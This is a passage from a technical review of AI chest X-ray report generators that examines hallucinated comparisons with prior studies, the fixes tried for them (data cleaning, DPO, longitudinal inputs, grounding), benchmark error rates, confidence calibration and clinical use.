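Radiologists often have a patient's earlier X-rays open while they dictate, so their reports contain many phrases such as "unchanged" and "increased since the prior study". R2Gen and the X-ray version of M2 receive only the current examination but learn to write the same phrases, so their comparisons are made up. A false "improved" could persuade a doctor that a treatment is working. Even "cardiac size is unchanged", which sounds harmless, leaves out whether the heart is enlarged.

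### Why training produces them

Take a group of X-rays that all show a heart of normal size. Suppose 60% of the radiologists' reports call its size "unchanged" and 40% call it "normal", depending on whether the radiologist had an earlier image. The model can't see which case it is in. If it gives the two words probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, its average cross-entropy loss on that word is

$$-0.6\log 0.60-0.4\log 0.40=0.67$$

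A model that rarely predicted "unchanged", giving it a probability of only 0.01 and "normal" 0.99, would have a loss of 2.77. Training therefore pushes the probability of "unchanged" towards 0.60. The model then picks the most probable word, which is also why R2Gen left out consolidation, so it writes "unchanged" for every patient in the group, including those who have never had an X-ray before.

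The usual scores do little to discourage made-up comparisons with earlier X-rays. BLEU gives credit for "unchanged" whenever the reference report contains the word, and CheXbert's labels record whether a finding is present, not whether it has changed.

An example from Miura and colleagues shows how arbitrary these comparisons can be. The radiologist described a large right pleural effusion as "unchanged in size". R2Gen generated a report that cited a "direct comparison with the next preceding similar study" and described the effusions as increased. M2, trained with the BERTScore reward, generated "interval improvement of the right pleural effusion". Neither model had an earlier image or report. Training with factual rewards didn't eliminate the problem. In another example, M2 with fact_ENTNLI described the lung volumes as "lower compared to the prior chest radiograph", although the reference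 report doesn't mention lung volumes.

### Deleting comparisons from the training reports

One remedy is to remove the comparisons from the reports before training. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched MIMIC-CXR for 18 keywords that usually signal a comparison and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. "Unchanged" alone appeared in 28.5%. The 76.3% figure is somewhat too high, because "change" also occurs in phrases such as "degenerative changes in the spine".

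They tried two ways of removing the comparisons. In the first, a classifier flagged suspect sentences and GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, rewrote them. In the second, a BERT model called GILBERT marked every token as "keep" or "remove", and a program deleted those marked "remove". They developed both on 103 reports edited by hand. GILBERT reached an F1 of 0.84 for which tokens were removed, and the GPT-3 method reached 0.56. This measure favours deletion, since it penalises GPT-3 for harmless rewording. GILBERT was also cheaper, so they ran it on the whole collection and released the result as *CXR-PRO*.

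The number of keywords fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. Deletion sometimes leaves fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." It also can't supply information the radiologist left out. If the original states only that the heart size is stable, an editor needs the image or another source to tell whether the heart is normal.

To test the effect, Ramesh and colleagues trained a new version of the retrieval system CXR-RePaiR on the original and the edited reports. A radiologist and two medical students had removed or rewritten the comparisons in the test references. With the edited training reports, the best BERTScore rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351 and the best RadGraph F1 from 0.1083 to 0.1112. Ramesh and colleagues call the first gain an absolute improvement of 2.57%, but it is relative. Some of that gain may come from omitting words that the edited references no longer contain,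 so the scores are weak evidence that the system read the X-rays better.

Training only on patients' first X-rays in a dataset would not solve the problem. In *LLM-RG4*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) selected MIMIC-CXR studies with a single view and no earlier study in the dataset, and still found comparisons in 39.9% of the training reports. Presumably, many of these patients had X-rays before the dataset begins, or had other kinds of scans.

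Wang and colleagues had a large language model rewrite each report to fit the inputs that the generator would receive. A classifier called DiscBERT checked the result, for up to three rounds, and they discarded reports whose CheXbert labels had changed. They then used DiscBERT to count generated reports with content that a single image cannot support, such as comparisons, earlier procedures and phone calls to doctors. The share was 77.9% for R2Gen, 69.5% for R2GenCMN and 1.5% for their own model. It was 91.7% for R2GenGPT, which writes with a language model of seven billion parameters, so a larger decoder alone doesn't remove the problem. The 1.5% is probably too low, because the same classifier had filtered their model's training data and would miss the same phrases in both places.

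### Training the model to prefer reports without comparisons

It is also possible to correct a model after its main training. Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*, used pairs of reports on the same X-ray. The rejected report $y_l$ was the radiologist's original, and the preferred report $y_w$ was a copy from which GPT-4 had removed comparisons. For example, "Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present". Direct preference optimization, or DPO, minimizes

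$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

where $\pi$ is the probability under the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model, and $\beta$ is 0.1. At the start both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred report becomes ten times as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, the loss falls to 0.49. Ordinary training only raises the probability of the text it is given, whereas DPO also lowers the probability of the unwanted version.

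Most lines are the same in both reports, and Banerjee and colleagues worried that the standard loss would penalize these correct lines too. They therefore multiplied the log-probabilities of the shared lines by a weight $\gamma$, where 1 gives standard DPO and 0 ignores those lines. The first two columns of results cover 1,383 MIMIC-CXR studies, with comparisons counted by keyword and RadGraph F1 computed against cleaned references. For the last column, a radiologist or a radiology resident read the reports for 33 studies.

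| Training | Lines with a comparison, per report | RadGraph F1 | Reports with a major error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 0.192 | 64% |
| Ordinary training on GPT-4's versions | 1.28 | 0.252 | 61% |
| DPO, $\gamma=1$ | 0.42 | 0.193 | 64% |
| DPO, $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.28 | 0.176 | 85% |
| DPO, $\gamma=0$ | 0.39 | 0.195 | 70% |

DPO cut the invented comparisons by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. Two of the three versions kept the starting model's RadGraph F1, but the one that suppressed comparisons most had a lower score and more major errors. The rise from 64% to 85% is only seven reports, so chance could explain much of it. Oddly, the middle value of $\gamma$ gave the most extreme results, which suggests that the choice of training checkpoint also mattered.

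All three DPO versions scored lower on RadGraph F1, by about 0.06 or more, than the model given ordinary training on the same reports. Banerjee and colleagues didn't test ordinary training followed by DPO, which might have combined the benefits.

They conclude that clean data alone cannot stop the model from inventing comparisons, but their data weren't very clean. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the comparisons. By the keyword count, the 19,806 edited training reports still had 23,169 lines with a comparison, or 1.17 per report. A model that learned to imitate them should write about that many, and the one with ordinary training wrote 1.28 per report.

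### Giving the model the earlier examination

Removing comparisons keeps the report from describing changes the model couldn't see, but it also makes the report less useful, since doctors often order a follow-up X-ray to find out what has changed. The alternative is to give the model the earlier X-ray and report that the radiologist had. In *Utilizing Longitudinal Chest X-Rays and Reports to Pre-Fill Radiology Reports*, Zhu, Mathai and colleagues (2023) selected 26,625 MIMIC-CXR patients with at least two visits and trained a model on the current image together with the previous image and report.

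The model first encodes the three inputs separately. Cross-attention then passes information in both directions between the previous image and the previous report, and the model combines the two results into a single record of the last visit.

The decoder is hierarchical in that each block has two parts. The first part, $D^I$, attends to the current image, and the second, $D^L$, attends to the record of the last visit. If $H$ holds the text vectors entering the block, the calculation is

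$$H'=0.8H+0.2\,D^I(H),\qquad \text{output}=D^I(H)+D^L(H')$$

followed by normalization. The second part thus works from text vectors that already contain some information about the current image. The memory is R2Gen's, except that Zhu and colleagues first align it with the encoded images through attention, so it no longer depends only on the words written so far.

They retrained the older models on the same patients. F1 covers the CheXpert labeller's 14 observations.

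| Model | Earlier material it receives | BLEU-4 | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain transformer | none | 0.085 | 0.390 |
| R2Gen | none | 0.087 | 0.379 |
| R2GenCMN | none | 0.085 | 0.449 |
| Zhu and colleagues | image | 0.092 | 0.412 |
| Zhu and colleagues | report | 0.094 | 0.466 |
| Zhu and colleagues | image and report | 0.099 | 0.480 |

R2Gen had a slightly lower F1 than the plain transformer, further evidence that its memory contributes little to clinical accuracy. Adding the earlier report raised F1 by 0.076 over the plain transformer, while adding the earlier image raised it by only 0.022. Both versions also include the new memory, so the gains don't come from the added input alone. Still, the earlier report was clearly more useful than the earlier image. Zhu and colleagues suspect this is because its text can often be copied directly into the new report.

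Training a model with earlier studies also helps when it is later given none. In *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Google's MedGemma-4B, one on single images and one with earlier studies, the reason for the X-ray and other context where available. They tested both without any context and searched the output for 33 words and phrases such as "new", "stable" and "worsening". At least one appeared in 22.9% of findings sections from the version trained on single images, compared with 10.7% from the version trained with context. For impressions, the shares were 43.8% and 25.8%. A model trained on cases with and without earlier studies can learn to make comparisons only when it has an earlier study. It evidently learns this imperfectly, although some of the words, such as "developed", can appear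 without a comparison.

Invented comparisons were still common in late 2026. Fan and colleagues report that, in the small test on patients from Dalian, reviewers found an invented comparison in 8 of 22 cases.

### Reading the change or copying the old report

A model with access to an earlier report can score well by repeating it, because many findings persist from one visit to the next. Zhu and colleagues found that when a finding had the same label in the old and new reference reports, their model's label matched in 88.96% of cases. When the label had changed, the model was wrong in 84.42% of cases. Copying the old labels would make both figures 100%, so the model behaved much as if it were copying. It failed mostly when findings had changed, such as when a pneumothorax had healed or a new one had appeared, which is when a comparison matters most.

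Newer models have the same weakness. *MC-CXR* (Lee, Kim and Choi, 2026) gave ten models a current X-ray and asked them to choose its main finding from 12 options. It then added an earlier report, either genuine or altered by a radiologist to suggest a different finding. It also tested the effect of adding an earlier X-ray, either the patient's own or a misleading one from another patient. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered as follows.

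| Added to the current X-ray | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.4% |
| Genuine earlier report | 41.2% |
| Misleading earlier report | 15.4% |
| Genuine earlier image | 30.8% |
| Misleading earlier image | 29.2% |

GPT-5.5's accuracy rose or fell sharply depending on the earlier report, but the earlier image hardly changed it. When GPT-5.5 answered correctly from the current X-ray but got the case wrong after reading a misleading earlier report, it chose the report's false finding 74.4% of the time. A real earlier report misleads in the same way whenever the patient's condition has changed since it was written.

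The test has limits. The models had to pick one option instead of writing a report, and they had to answer directly, so a model that reasons at length first might do better. GPT-5.5's 74.4% is also based on fewer than 73 cases, because it recognised so few findings from the image alone.

Comparing X-rays is hard for models even when they have no old report to copy. In *MI-CXR*, Cho, Han and Do (2026) showed 14 models five X-rays of the same patient in chronological order and asked, for example, when an abnormality had appeared or resolved. The models averaged 29.3% correct on five-option questions, where guessing gives 20%. The best, InternVL3.5-38B, reached 41.8%, and GPT-5.2, since superseded, reached 41.1%. Many models could plausibly describe a change between two visits but failed to combine such descriptions into a consistent history.

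Changing the order of the X-rays tests whether a model is following the images. In *CheXthought* (2026), MedGemma 1.5 described the course of disease correctly in 59% of cases when the X-rays were in the right order but in only 24% when the order was reversed, as one would expect if it often assumed a typical course. The paper's own model, CheXthought-VLM, fell only from 95% to 87%, so training can make a model follow the images much more reliably.

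Small changes remain difficult to report. *TIM* (2026), which describes a generator built for follow-up examinations, includes a case in which the model failed to report that a small consolidation had shrunk rapidly. Progress is also hard to compare between systems, because there is no standard method for scoring descriptions of change, as *Standardizing Longitudinal Radiology Report Evaluation via Large Language Model Annotation* (2026) points out. MAIRA-2, a larger report generator, takes the earlier image as input but doesn't classify findings as worse, better or stable. *TRACE* (2026) adds that classification as an explicit step.

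The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), from the developer of a commercial system, says that a single pass over both examinations handles obvious worsening but has more trouble with subtler changes, such as a fracture that only the newer image shows. The production version therefore reads each study independently and then compares the results. This prevents copying, because the old report can't influence the reading of the new image, but a missed finding can turn into a false change. If the system overlooks an old fracture on the first X-ray and detects it on the second, the comparison will report a new fracture.

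## Large vision-language models on the same task

M2 and R2Gen learned to write from radiology reports alone. Since about 2023, most developers have instead built vision-language models by connecting a large language model, which already writes well, to an image encoder trained on X-rays. Among models trained to imitate reports, the vision-language models are clearly more accurate. But a small network trained with a clinical reward does about as well as they do on the one score that allows a direct comparison. In the largest public test, even the best vision-language models made significant errors in more than half of their reports on abnormal X-rays.

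### How MAIRA-2 reads an examination

*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid and colleagues, 2024) describes a chest X-ray report generator from Microsoft with three parts. An image encoder with 87 million parameters, about as many as the whole of R2Gen, divides an X-ray of 518 by 518 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and turns each patch into a vector, which gives 37 rows of 37, or 1,369 vectors. A small four-layer network, the adapter, converts these vectors into the form that the language model uses for words. The language model, Vicuna, has seven billion parameters. It takes the image vectors and the text as one sequence and continues it with the report.

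The model accepts up to three images: the current frontal and lateral views and an earlier frontal view. It can also read the earlier report and the indication (the reason for the X-ray), technique and comparison sections of the current report. The comparison section records whether the radiologist consulted earlier images.

The image encoder learned from 1.4 million X-rays without their reports. Bannur and colleagues then froze it and trained the adapter and Vicuna with the ordinary cross-entropy loss on 510,848 examples from 226,077 patients. MIMIC-CXR supplied 31% of the examples and PadChest, a Spanish collection, 17%. Slightly more than half came from a private collection of US hospital data, so outsiders can't repeat the training, although they can use the released model.

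### Which inputs matter

Bannur and colleagues removed some of the extra inputs, either in both training and testing or only in testing, to find out what they contribute. The table covers 2,181 MIMIC-CXR test images of patients with an earlier study. F1 is macro-averaged over CheXbert's 14 findings. The last column gives the share of reports that compare the image with an earlier X-ray, which is 91.8% for the radiologists' reports.

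| Inputs removed | When | ROUGE-L | F1 | Reports with a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 38.4 | 43.7 | 85.6% |
| Earlier image and report | training and testing | 38.2 | 40.0 | 82.8% |
| Comparison section | training and testing | 34.9 | 41.9 | 86.4% |
| All of these | training and testing | 33.9 | 39.3 | 75.8% |
| All of these | testing only | 27.3 | 35.8 | 38.6% |

Adding the earlier image and report raises F1 by 3.7 points but hardly changes the text overlap, while adding the comparison section raises ROUGE-L by 3.5 points. Bannur and colleagues suspect that the comparison section affects whether the model mentions change, and that the model needs the earlier study to describe that change correctly. If so, part of MAIRA-2's lead on text-overlap scores comes from an input that shows what the radiologist had open while dictating.

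The last two rows are consistent with the MedGemma experiment by Kang and colleagues. A model that never had earlier studies invents comparisons in 75.8% of its reports. A model that trained with them still does so in 38.6% of its reports when they are missing.

Training MAIRA-2 without the lateral view did not lower its average score. On the test images that had a lateral view, the model trained without it scored 39.1, against 38.8 for the full model. Yet the full model had come to depend on the lateral view and the technique section. Removing both only at testing cut its F1 for pleural effusion from 71.4 to 64.7. Bannur and colleagues acknowledge that their model may take shortcuts through the text instead of making full use of the extra images.

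### A direct comparison with M2

MAIRA-2's results include the score that Miura and colleagues used for M2: CheXbert F1 on MIMIC-CXR findings sections, micro-averaged over the usual five findings.

| Model | Training | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| M2 | cross-entropy | 44.7 |
| M2 | BERTScore and a factual reward | 56.7 |
| Delbrouck and colleagues' small network | cross-entropy | 44.8 |
| Delbrouck and colleagues' small network | BERTScore and RadGraph reward | 62.2 |
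| MAIRA-2 | cross-entropy | 59.1 |

Among the models trained with cross-entropy alone, MAIRA-2 leads by more than 14 points. The RadGraph reward gave a much smaller network an even larger gain, although that network was never given an earlier report. The three-point difference between this network and MAIRA-2 is too small to rank them. Bannur and colleagues scored each frontal image separately and counted uncertain findings as negative, and the older papers may have treated uncertainty differently. Still, the table suggests that the training target matters about as much as the size of the language model.

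By an absolute standard, MAIRA-2's reports need much correction. Bannur and colleagues also developed RadFact, a score that uses a language model to check whether each sentence in the generated and reference reports follows from the other report. On MIMIC-CXR, only 52.9% of MAIRA-2's sentences followed from the reference report.

### Where the memory went

MAIRA-2 has no counterpart to M2's slots or R2Gen's memory matrix. Its language model stores general knowledge, such as which findings tend to occur together, in its seven billion parameters, including those in the feed-forward layers. It keeps track of the report so far by attending to the words it has already written, a job R2Gen gave to its matrix. Information about the patient is in the prompt, where a person can read or delete it, as in the experiments above.

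Some systems add retrieved text to the prompt as a further memory. *Hallucination Mitigating for Medical Report Generation* (Zhao, Xia and Li, 2026) describes a generator that searches 100,000 sentences from two training collections for the ten that best match the X-ray, then uses the five of those that best fit the patient's history. The paper reports an F1 of 0.415 on MIMIC-CXR, compared with 0.276 for R2Gen, but the two figures don't seem to measure the same thing. The 0.415 is almost exactly the harmonic mean of the model's overall precision and recall, whereas R2Gen's 0.276 appears to be a macro-average. Zhao and colleagues also rewarded their model during training for matching CheXpert labels, so the whole difference can't be attributed to retrieval.

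### Results from 2025 and 2026

The public leaderboard *ReXrank* tests generators on ReXGradient, a private set of 10,000 studies from 67 US sites. *Automated Chest X-ray Report Generation Remains Unsolved* (Zhang, Acosta and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 models on this set in a challenge that closed in March 2025. MAIRA-2's reports had no significant error in 92% of normal studies but in only 42% of abnormal ones. The best model on abnormal studies, MedVersa, reached 43%. Under a stricter criterion that allows no "actionable" error, MedVersa's figure fell to 12%.

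Using a large language model did not guarantee a high rank. CheXpertPlus-MIMIC and CvT2DistilGPT2-MIMIC, which don't use one, ranked above CheXagent, RaDialog and RadFM, which do. On IU X-Ray, CheXpertPlus-MIMIC ranked first of all 24 models. These ranks come from FineRadScore, in which a language model corrects a report line by line and rates the severity of each error, and many of the scores are close. Rank also depended on the hospital. MedVersa ranked first at several sites and between 17th and 20th at three others.

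MAIRA-2's RadGraph F1 on MIMIC-CXR was 0.131 in this challenge, compared with 0.346 in its own paper. Zhang and colleagues note that their set-up did not consistently give models the earlier studies they were designed to use. Missing inputs probably explain much of the gap, since they also lowered MAIRA-2's scores in the ablations. A model's leaderboard position therefore depends partly on the inputs it was given, and a hospital may be able to provide more.

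Liu and colleagues report that UniRG-CXR took the overall lead on ReXrank in January 2026. The model was trained on evaluation scores, which helps on a leaderboard that uses such scores, so the radiologists' error counts described earlier are better evidence that its reports are accurate.

*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared ten chest X-ray models with a template that calls everything normal. A language model counted the clinically significant errors, and radiologists who audited its decisions confirmed 93.6% of those errors. Several of the ten models left fewer significant errors than the template. That is a low standard for a radiologist's assistant, because the template misses every abnormality, though it never invents one. Most of the 13 generators for CT scans did not meet even that standard, because they added more unsupported findings than they correctly reported.

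The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* cites a 2026 study in the *American Journal of Roentgenology* in which radiologists from Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital compared some of these systems. The hallucination rate was 5.7% for Harrison.Rad 1, the company's earlier model, 10.8% for Google's Gemini 2.5, 19.3% for MAIRA-2 and 53.8% for MedRAX. Readers nevertheless chose Gemini 2.5 least often, less than 10% of the time, so a low hallucination rate is not enough to make a draft report useful. In a separate evaluation with 2,840 ratings, Harrison.Rad 1's reports were rated clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports.

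Harrison.ai trained the successor, Harrison.Rad 1.5, on about 6.5 million studies and oversampled rare findings, which R2Gen tended to omit. The company reports that in its own test, the model was the only system to pass a simulated British radiology examination. No regulator has cleared the model for clinical use.

### HalluCXR: errors of general-purpose models

*HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested six models on 856 frontal X-rays of 220 patients from MIMIC-CXR. For each image, the models had to describe all findings, answer a yes-or-no question about one finding, and give a differential diagnosis, which is a list of conditions that could explain the image. This produced 15,408 answers.

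The error rates come from six models that are now old. The GPT-6 series and Gemini 4 have since succeeded the two newest, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. InternVL2, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen2-VL are open models from 2024 with six or seven billion parameters, which Wang and Li ran in a compressed form. BiomedCLIP cannot write text and only matches the image against a list of findings. Progress since then may be modest on some tasks, though, since the newer GPT-5.5 did poorly on MC-CXR when it had only the current X-ray.

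Wang and Li looked for errors in two ways. A keyword program searched every answer for 12 kinds of abnormality, allowed for negation, and compared the result with the CheXpert labels of the radiologist's report. A Gemini model then sorted the errors of five models into eight types and rated their severity. GPT-5.1 acted as a second judge, so the errors reported for it come only from the keyword program, which detects only fabricated and missed findings.

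| Error type | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated finding | 22,560 | 50.3% |
| Missed finding | 13,542 | 30.2% |
| Faulty reasoning | 2,921 | 6.5% |
| Wrong severity | 1,888 | 4.2% |
| Invented detail | 1,311 | 2.9% |
| Wrong side or location | 1,299 | 2.9% |
| Stock text | 1,218 | 2.7% |
| Self-contradiction | 149 | 0.3% |
| Total | 44,888 | 100% |

The Gemini judge was too strict. Two team members trained in clinical informatics checked a sample of answers by hand. The judge flagged 171 of the 172 answers they considered faulty, but also 34 of the 38 they considered clean, so its counts and its ratings of severe errors are probably too high. The keyword program agreed much better with the annotators, with an F1 of 0.959.

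According to the keyword program, 62% to 82% of answers contained an error, depending on the model, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both had a rate of 71%. These figures combine three tasks, and the error rates differed greatly between them.

| Model | Describing all findings | Yes-or-no question | Differential diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86.9% | 29.8% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.7% | 20.8% | 97.2% |
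| LLaVA-NeXT | 81.7% | 20.9% | 98.8% |

The rates for differential diagnosis are hard to take at face value. The model is prompted to give possible explanations, but the program seems to count a condition as fabricated even if the model lists it only as a possibility.

The low error rates on yes-or-no questions are misleading too. The correct answer was "yes" 79% of the time, so a program that always answered "yes" would be wrong 21% of the time, almost the same error rate as Gemini 3 Flash and LLaVA-NeXT. When present and absent findings count equally, accuracy was 52.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, 50.0% for LLaVA-NeXT and 74.2% for GPT-5.1, compared with 50% for guessing.

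The models over-reported common findings, with the highest fabrication rates for lung opacity (29.6%), pleural effusion (28.2%) and an enlarged heart (24.1%). They omitted rare findings more often, including 75.0% of fractures and 71.2% of pneumothoraces. The pneumothorax figure pools all six models and is based on only 21 images, so it doesn't give the miss rate of GPT-5.1 or any other single model.

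General-purpose models often report abnormalities on normal X-rays. On the 153 images without any listed abnormality, Gemini 3 Flash made an error in 89.1% of its answers and GPT-5.1 in 54.0%. A radiologist would have to delete false findings from many of the easiest cases. R2Gen made the opposite mistake of writing normal sentences for patients with disease.

### Tying each sentence to a place in the image

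A radiologist can check "small left pneumothorax" faster if the report also shows where to look. A grounded report links each sentence that describes something with a location to one or more boxes on the image. Sentences such as "No pneumothorax" have no box.

MAIRA-2 can write such reports because Bannur and colleagues added 200 tokens to Vicuna's vocabulary, 100 for horizontal positions and 100 for vertical ones. Four tokens define a box by its top left and bottom right corners. The training data included 72,226 grounded reports, most of them private. A few thousand came from the bilingual collection that Microsoft Research announced in *PadChest-GR*. The University of Alicante developed that collection with Microsoft and other partners.

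RadFact accepts a box if at least half of its area lies inside the matching reference boxes. On a private US test set, MAIRA-2 scored as follows.

| What RadFact measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Generated sentences that are correct | 74.1% |
| Correct sentences with a box whose box is also in the right place | 68.8% |
| All sentences with a box that are correct and in the right place | 33.5% |

Only about 49% of the sentences with a box were correct, regardless of where the box was (the last figure divided by the one above it). Boxes mostly mark abnormalities, so the 74.1% for all sentences depends heavily on correct statements about normal findings.

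A thoracic radiologist who reviewed 20 of these reports was more positive, accepting 123 of 135 sentences unchanged and judging the reports acceptable as drafts, comparable to the work of a junior to mid-level trainee. Of the 25 corrections, 15 were for missed findings, two of which were clinically significant.

Boxes help people check a report, but learning to draw them did not make MAIRA-2's ordinary reports noticeably more accurate. Its F1 over 14 CheXbert findings was 42.7 with grounded training and 41.8 without, and the confidence intervals overlap.

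Messina, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *CURE*, took a different approach. They trained MedGemma, with four billion parameters, to locate and describe one named part of the body at a time, such as the left clavicle. A single X-ray yields dozens of these exercises, including many about healthy anatomy. The training program regularly tests the model and then draws more examples from the datasets and body parts on which it does worst. If $s_i$ is the model's score on dataset $i$, a blend of box accuracy and text accuracy, the share of new examples from that dataset is

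$$p_i=\frac{1-s_i}{\sum_j(1-s_j)}$$

With scores of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the three datasets would supply 13%, 33% and 53% of the next examples.

CURE places boxes more accurately than MAIRA-2 by the usual measure, intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For named parts of the body, CURE scored 0.601 and MAIRA-2 scored 0.249. For phrases in PadChest-GR, the scores were 0.453 and 0.280. On VinDr-CXR, which CURE was not trained on, they were 0.243 and 0.161.

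The evidence on fabricated findings is less convincing. Messina and colleagues asked both models to locate and describe six parts of the body in 300 cases each. A Gemini model then compared the descriptions with the radiologists' reports.

| Part of the body | False abnormality, MAIRA-2 | False abnormality, CURE |
|---|---|---|
| Left clavicle | 59.0% | 1.0% |
| Right clavicle | 62.7% | 1.0% |
| Spine | 12.7% | 6.3% |
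| Left lung | 12.0% | 7.0% |
| Right lung | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| Outline of the heart | 2.0% | 25.7% |
| Average | 26.5% | 8.8% |

The clavicles account for the entire average gain. Over the other four parts, MAIRA-2 averages 9.3% and CURE 12.7%. MAIRA-2 had learned to draw boxes mainly around abnormalities, so when prompted to locate a healthy clavicle, it tended to report a fracture. Messina and colleagues offer much the same explanation. But CURE did much worse on the heart, which nearly every report describes, whereas an ordinary report request doesn't mention the clavicles.

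On the MIMIC-CXR test set, CURE can join its descriptions of 29 parts of the body into one report. Complete reports show a trade-off between precision and recall, both micro-averaged over CheXbert labels.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| MAIRA-2, text only | 0.578 | 0.533 |
| MAIRA-2, with boxes | 0.639 | 0.397 |
| CURE, 29 parts of the body | 0.446 | 0.749 |

When CURE works through the body one part at a time, it finds far more of what the radiologist reported, but more than half of the findings it asserts are absent from the reference. When MAIRA-2 is asked for bounding boxes, it reports fewer abnormalities, but a larger share of those it reports are correct. CURE's long reports and MAIRA-2's text-only reports have almost the same F1 (0.559 and 0.554), so the choice between them depends on whether a hospital would rather have its radiologists delete false findings or look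 for missed ones.

Other systems check the text after writing it. FactCheXcker (2025) corrects measurements in finished reports, according to Wang and Li. CogRad's sentence checker, described earlier, still let many unsupported findings through.

### Does confidence predict errors?

A model that knew when it was likely to be wrong could leave a finding out or pass the case to a radiologist. Wang and Li asked their six models to state a confidence between 0 and 100% with every answer, and compared it with how often the answers were free of errors. The expected calibration error, or ECE, sorts the answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gap:

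$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of answers in group $b$ and $n$ is the total. Qwen2-VL had the worst result, 0.725. Its stated confidence was 100% for 89% of its answers, and 73.6% of those answers contained an error. That group contributes 0.89 × 0.736, or about 0.66, of the 0.725. GPT-5.1 scored 0.411 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.113.

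A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. If half of its answers are wrong and it always states 50%, its ECE is zero, but its confidence is useless for choosing which answers to check. A more direct test is whether confidence helps to separate faulty answers from clean ones. Wang and Li found that answer length alone separated them with an AUC of 0.843. Adding stated confidence, question type and the number of findings in the image raised the AUC only to 0.858, so stated confidence added very little.

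Length is a weaker warning sign than the result for all answers together suggests, because yes-or-no answers, which are both short and more often correct, inflate that result. For descriptions of all findings, the task closest to report writing, the AUC for length was only 0.645. Wang and Li's suggested limit of 745 characters would flag most of GPT-5.1's descriptions, which average 2,084 characters.

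As with R2Gen's rare findings, the probabilities that a model assigns to its own words depend on phrasing as well as diagnosis, so they may not be a better measure than a number it writes on request.

Agreement between models is more informative. Wang and Li kept only the findings that enough of the six models mentioned.

| Votes required | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.293 | 0.876 |
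| 2 | 0.423 | 0.700 |
| 3 | 0.576 | 0.470 |
| 4 | 0.846 | 0.273 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.192 |
| 6 | 1.000 | 0.149 |

Every finding that five models agreed on was in the radiologist's report, but these were only 19% of the findings radiologists reported. Giving better-calibrated models more weight improved the balance between precision (0.501) and recall (0.642). Three of the models together did almost as well as all six, at half the cost. Voting can therefore show a radiologist which findings are safest to accept. It is much less useful for deciding that an X-ray needs no further look, because a finding that few or no models mention may still be there.

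## AI-drafted reports in hospitals and before regulators

Developers mostly intend report generators to write drafts that a radiologist edits and signs, so the errors that matter to patients are those that remain after editing. There is little research on these errors because, as *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026) points out, most studies evaluate algorithms alone rather than as radiologists use them. The trials so far suggest that drafts save time without making the average report worse. But in experiments with deliberately wrong suggestions, even experienced readers often accepted them.

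### Daily use at Northwestern

*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) studied a generator in live use at Northwestern Medicine, a 12-hospital system based in Chicago. Within seconds of each X-ray, radiologists could load a draft in their usual reporting software by choosing a template. The generator has about 211 million parameters, far fewer than MAIRA-2, and handles X-rays of any part of the body. Along with the image, it receives an earlier examination, the reason for the X-ray and the name of the radiologist who will read it.

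Between November 2023 and April 2024, radiologists used the drafts for 11,980 X-rays, including 9,791 chest X-rays. Huang and colleagues compared these with an equal number that the same radiologists had read just before they began using drafts. The average time to document an X-ray fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds, or 15.5%. Given the margin of error, the true saving could be anywhere from 8 to 51 seconds. Radiologists who didn't use the drafts showed no change over the period, so a general speed-up is unlikely to explain the drop.

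The total saving is less certain. A saving of 29.4 seconds on each of 11,980 X-rays comes to 98 hours, but Huang and colleagues put the net saving at "over 63 documentation hours", which is about 19 seconds per X-ray. The gap may arise because their averages come from a statistical model that doesn't give every X-ray equal weight.

Before signing the drafts, the radiologists made about 31 word changes per 100 words of draft for the median chest X-ray, and about 63 for other X-rays. Some of these changes would have been stylistic, so the figures don't measure how many errors the radiologists corrected.

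Other radiologists rated the clinical accuracy of 800 reports on a four-point scale, without knowing which had started as drafts, and found no difference. Corrections issued after signing, called addenda, were similarly rare, with 17 for the reports that began as drafts and 16 for the earlier ones.

Neither check would reliably reveal a moderate rise in serious errors. The chest comparison had 200 reports in each group. If 5% of ordinary reports contain a serious error, that is ten reports, and the margin of error for the difference between groups is about four percentage points. Serious errors could therefore nearly double without a count showing it, although ratings on a four-point scale carry somewhat more information than a count. With 17 addenda against 16, the true rate with drafts could be anywhere from about half to twice the rate without them. Addenda also record only errors that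 somebody noticed later.

The trial was not randomized. Radiologists could decide when to load a draft, and if they did so more often for simple cases, part of the time saved would be due to those cases being quicker to report. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their results need experimental confirmation.

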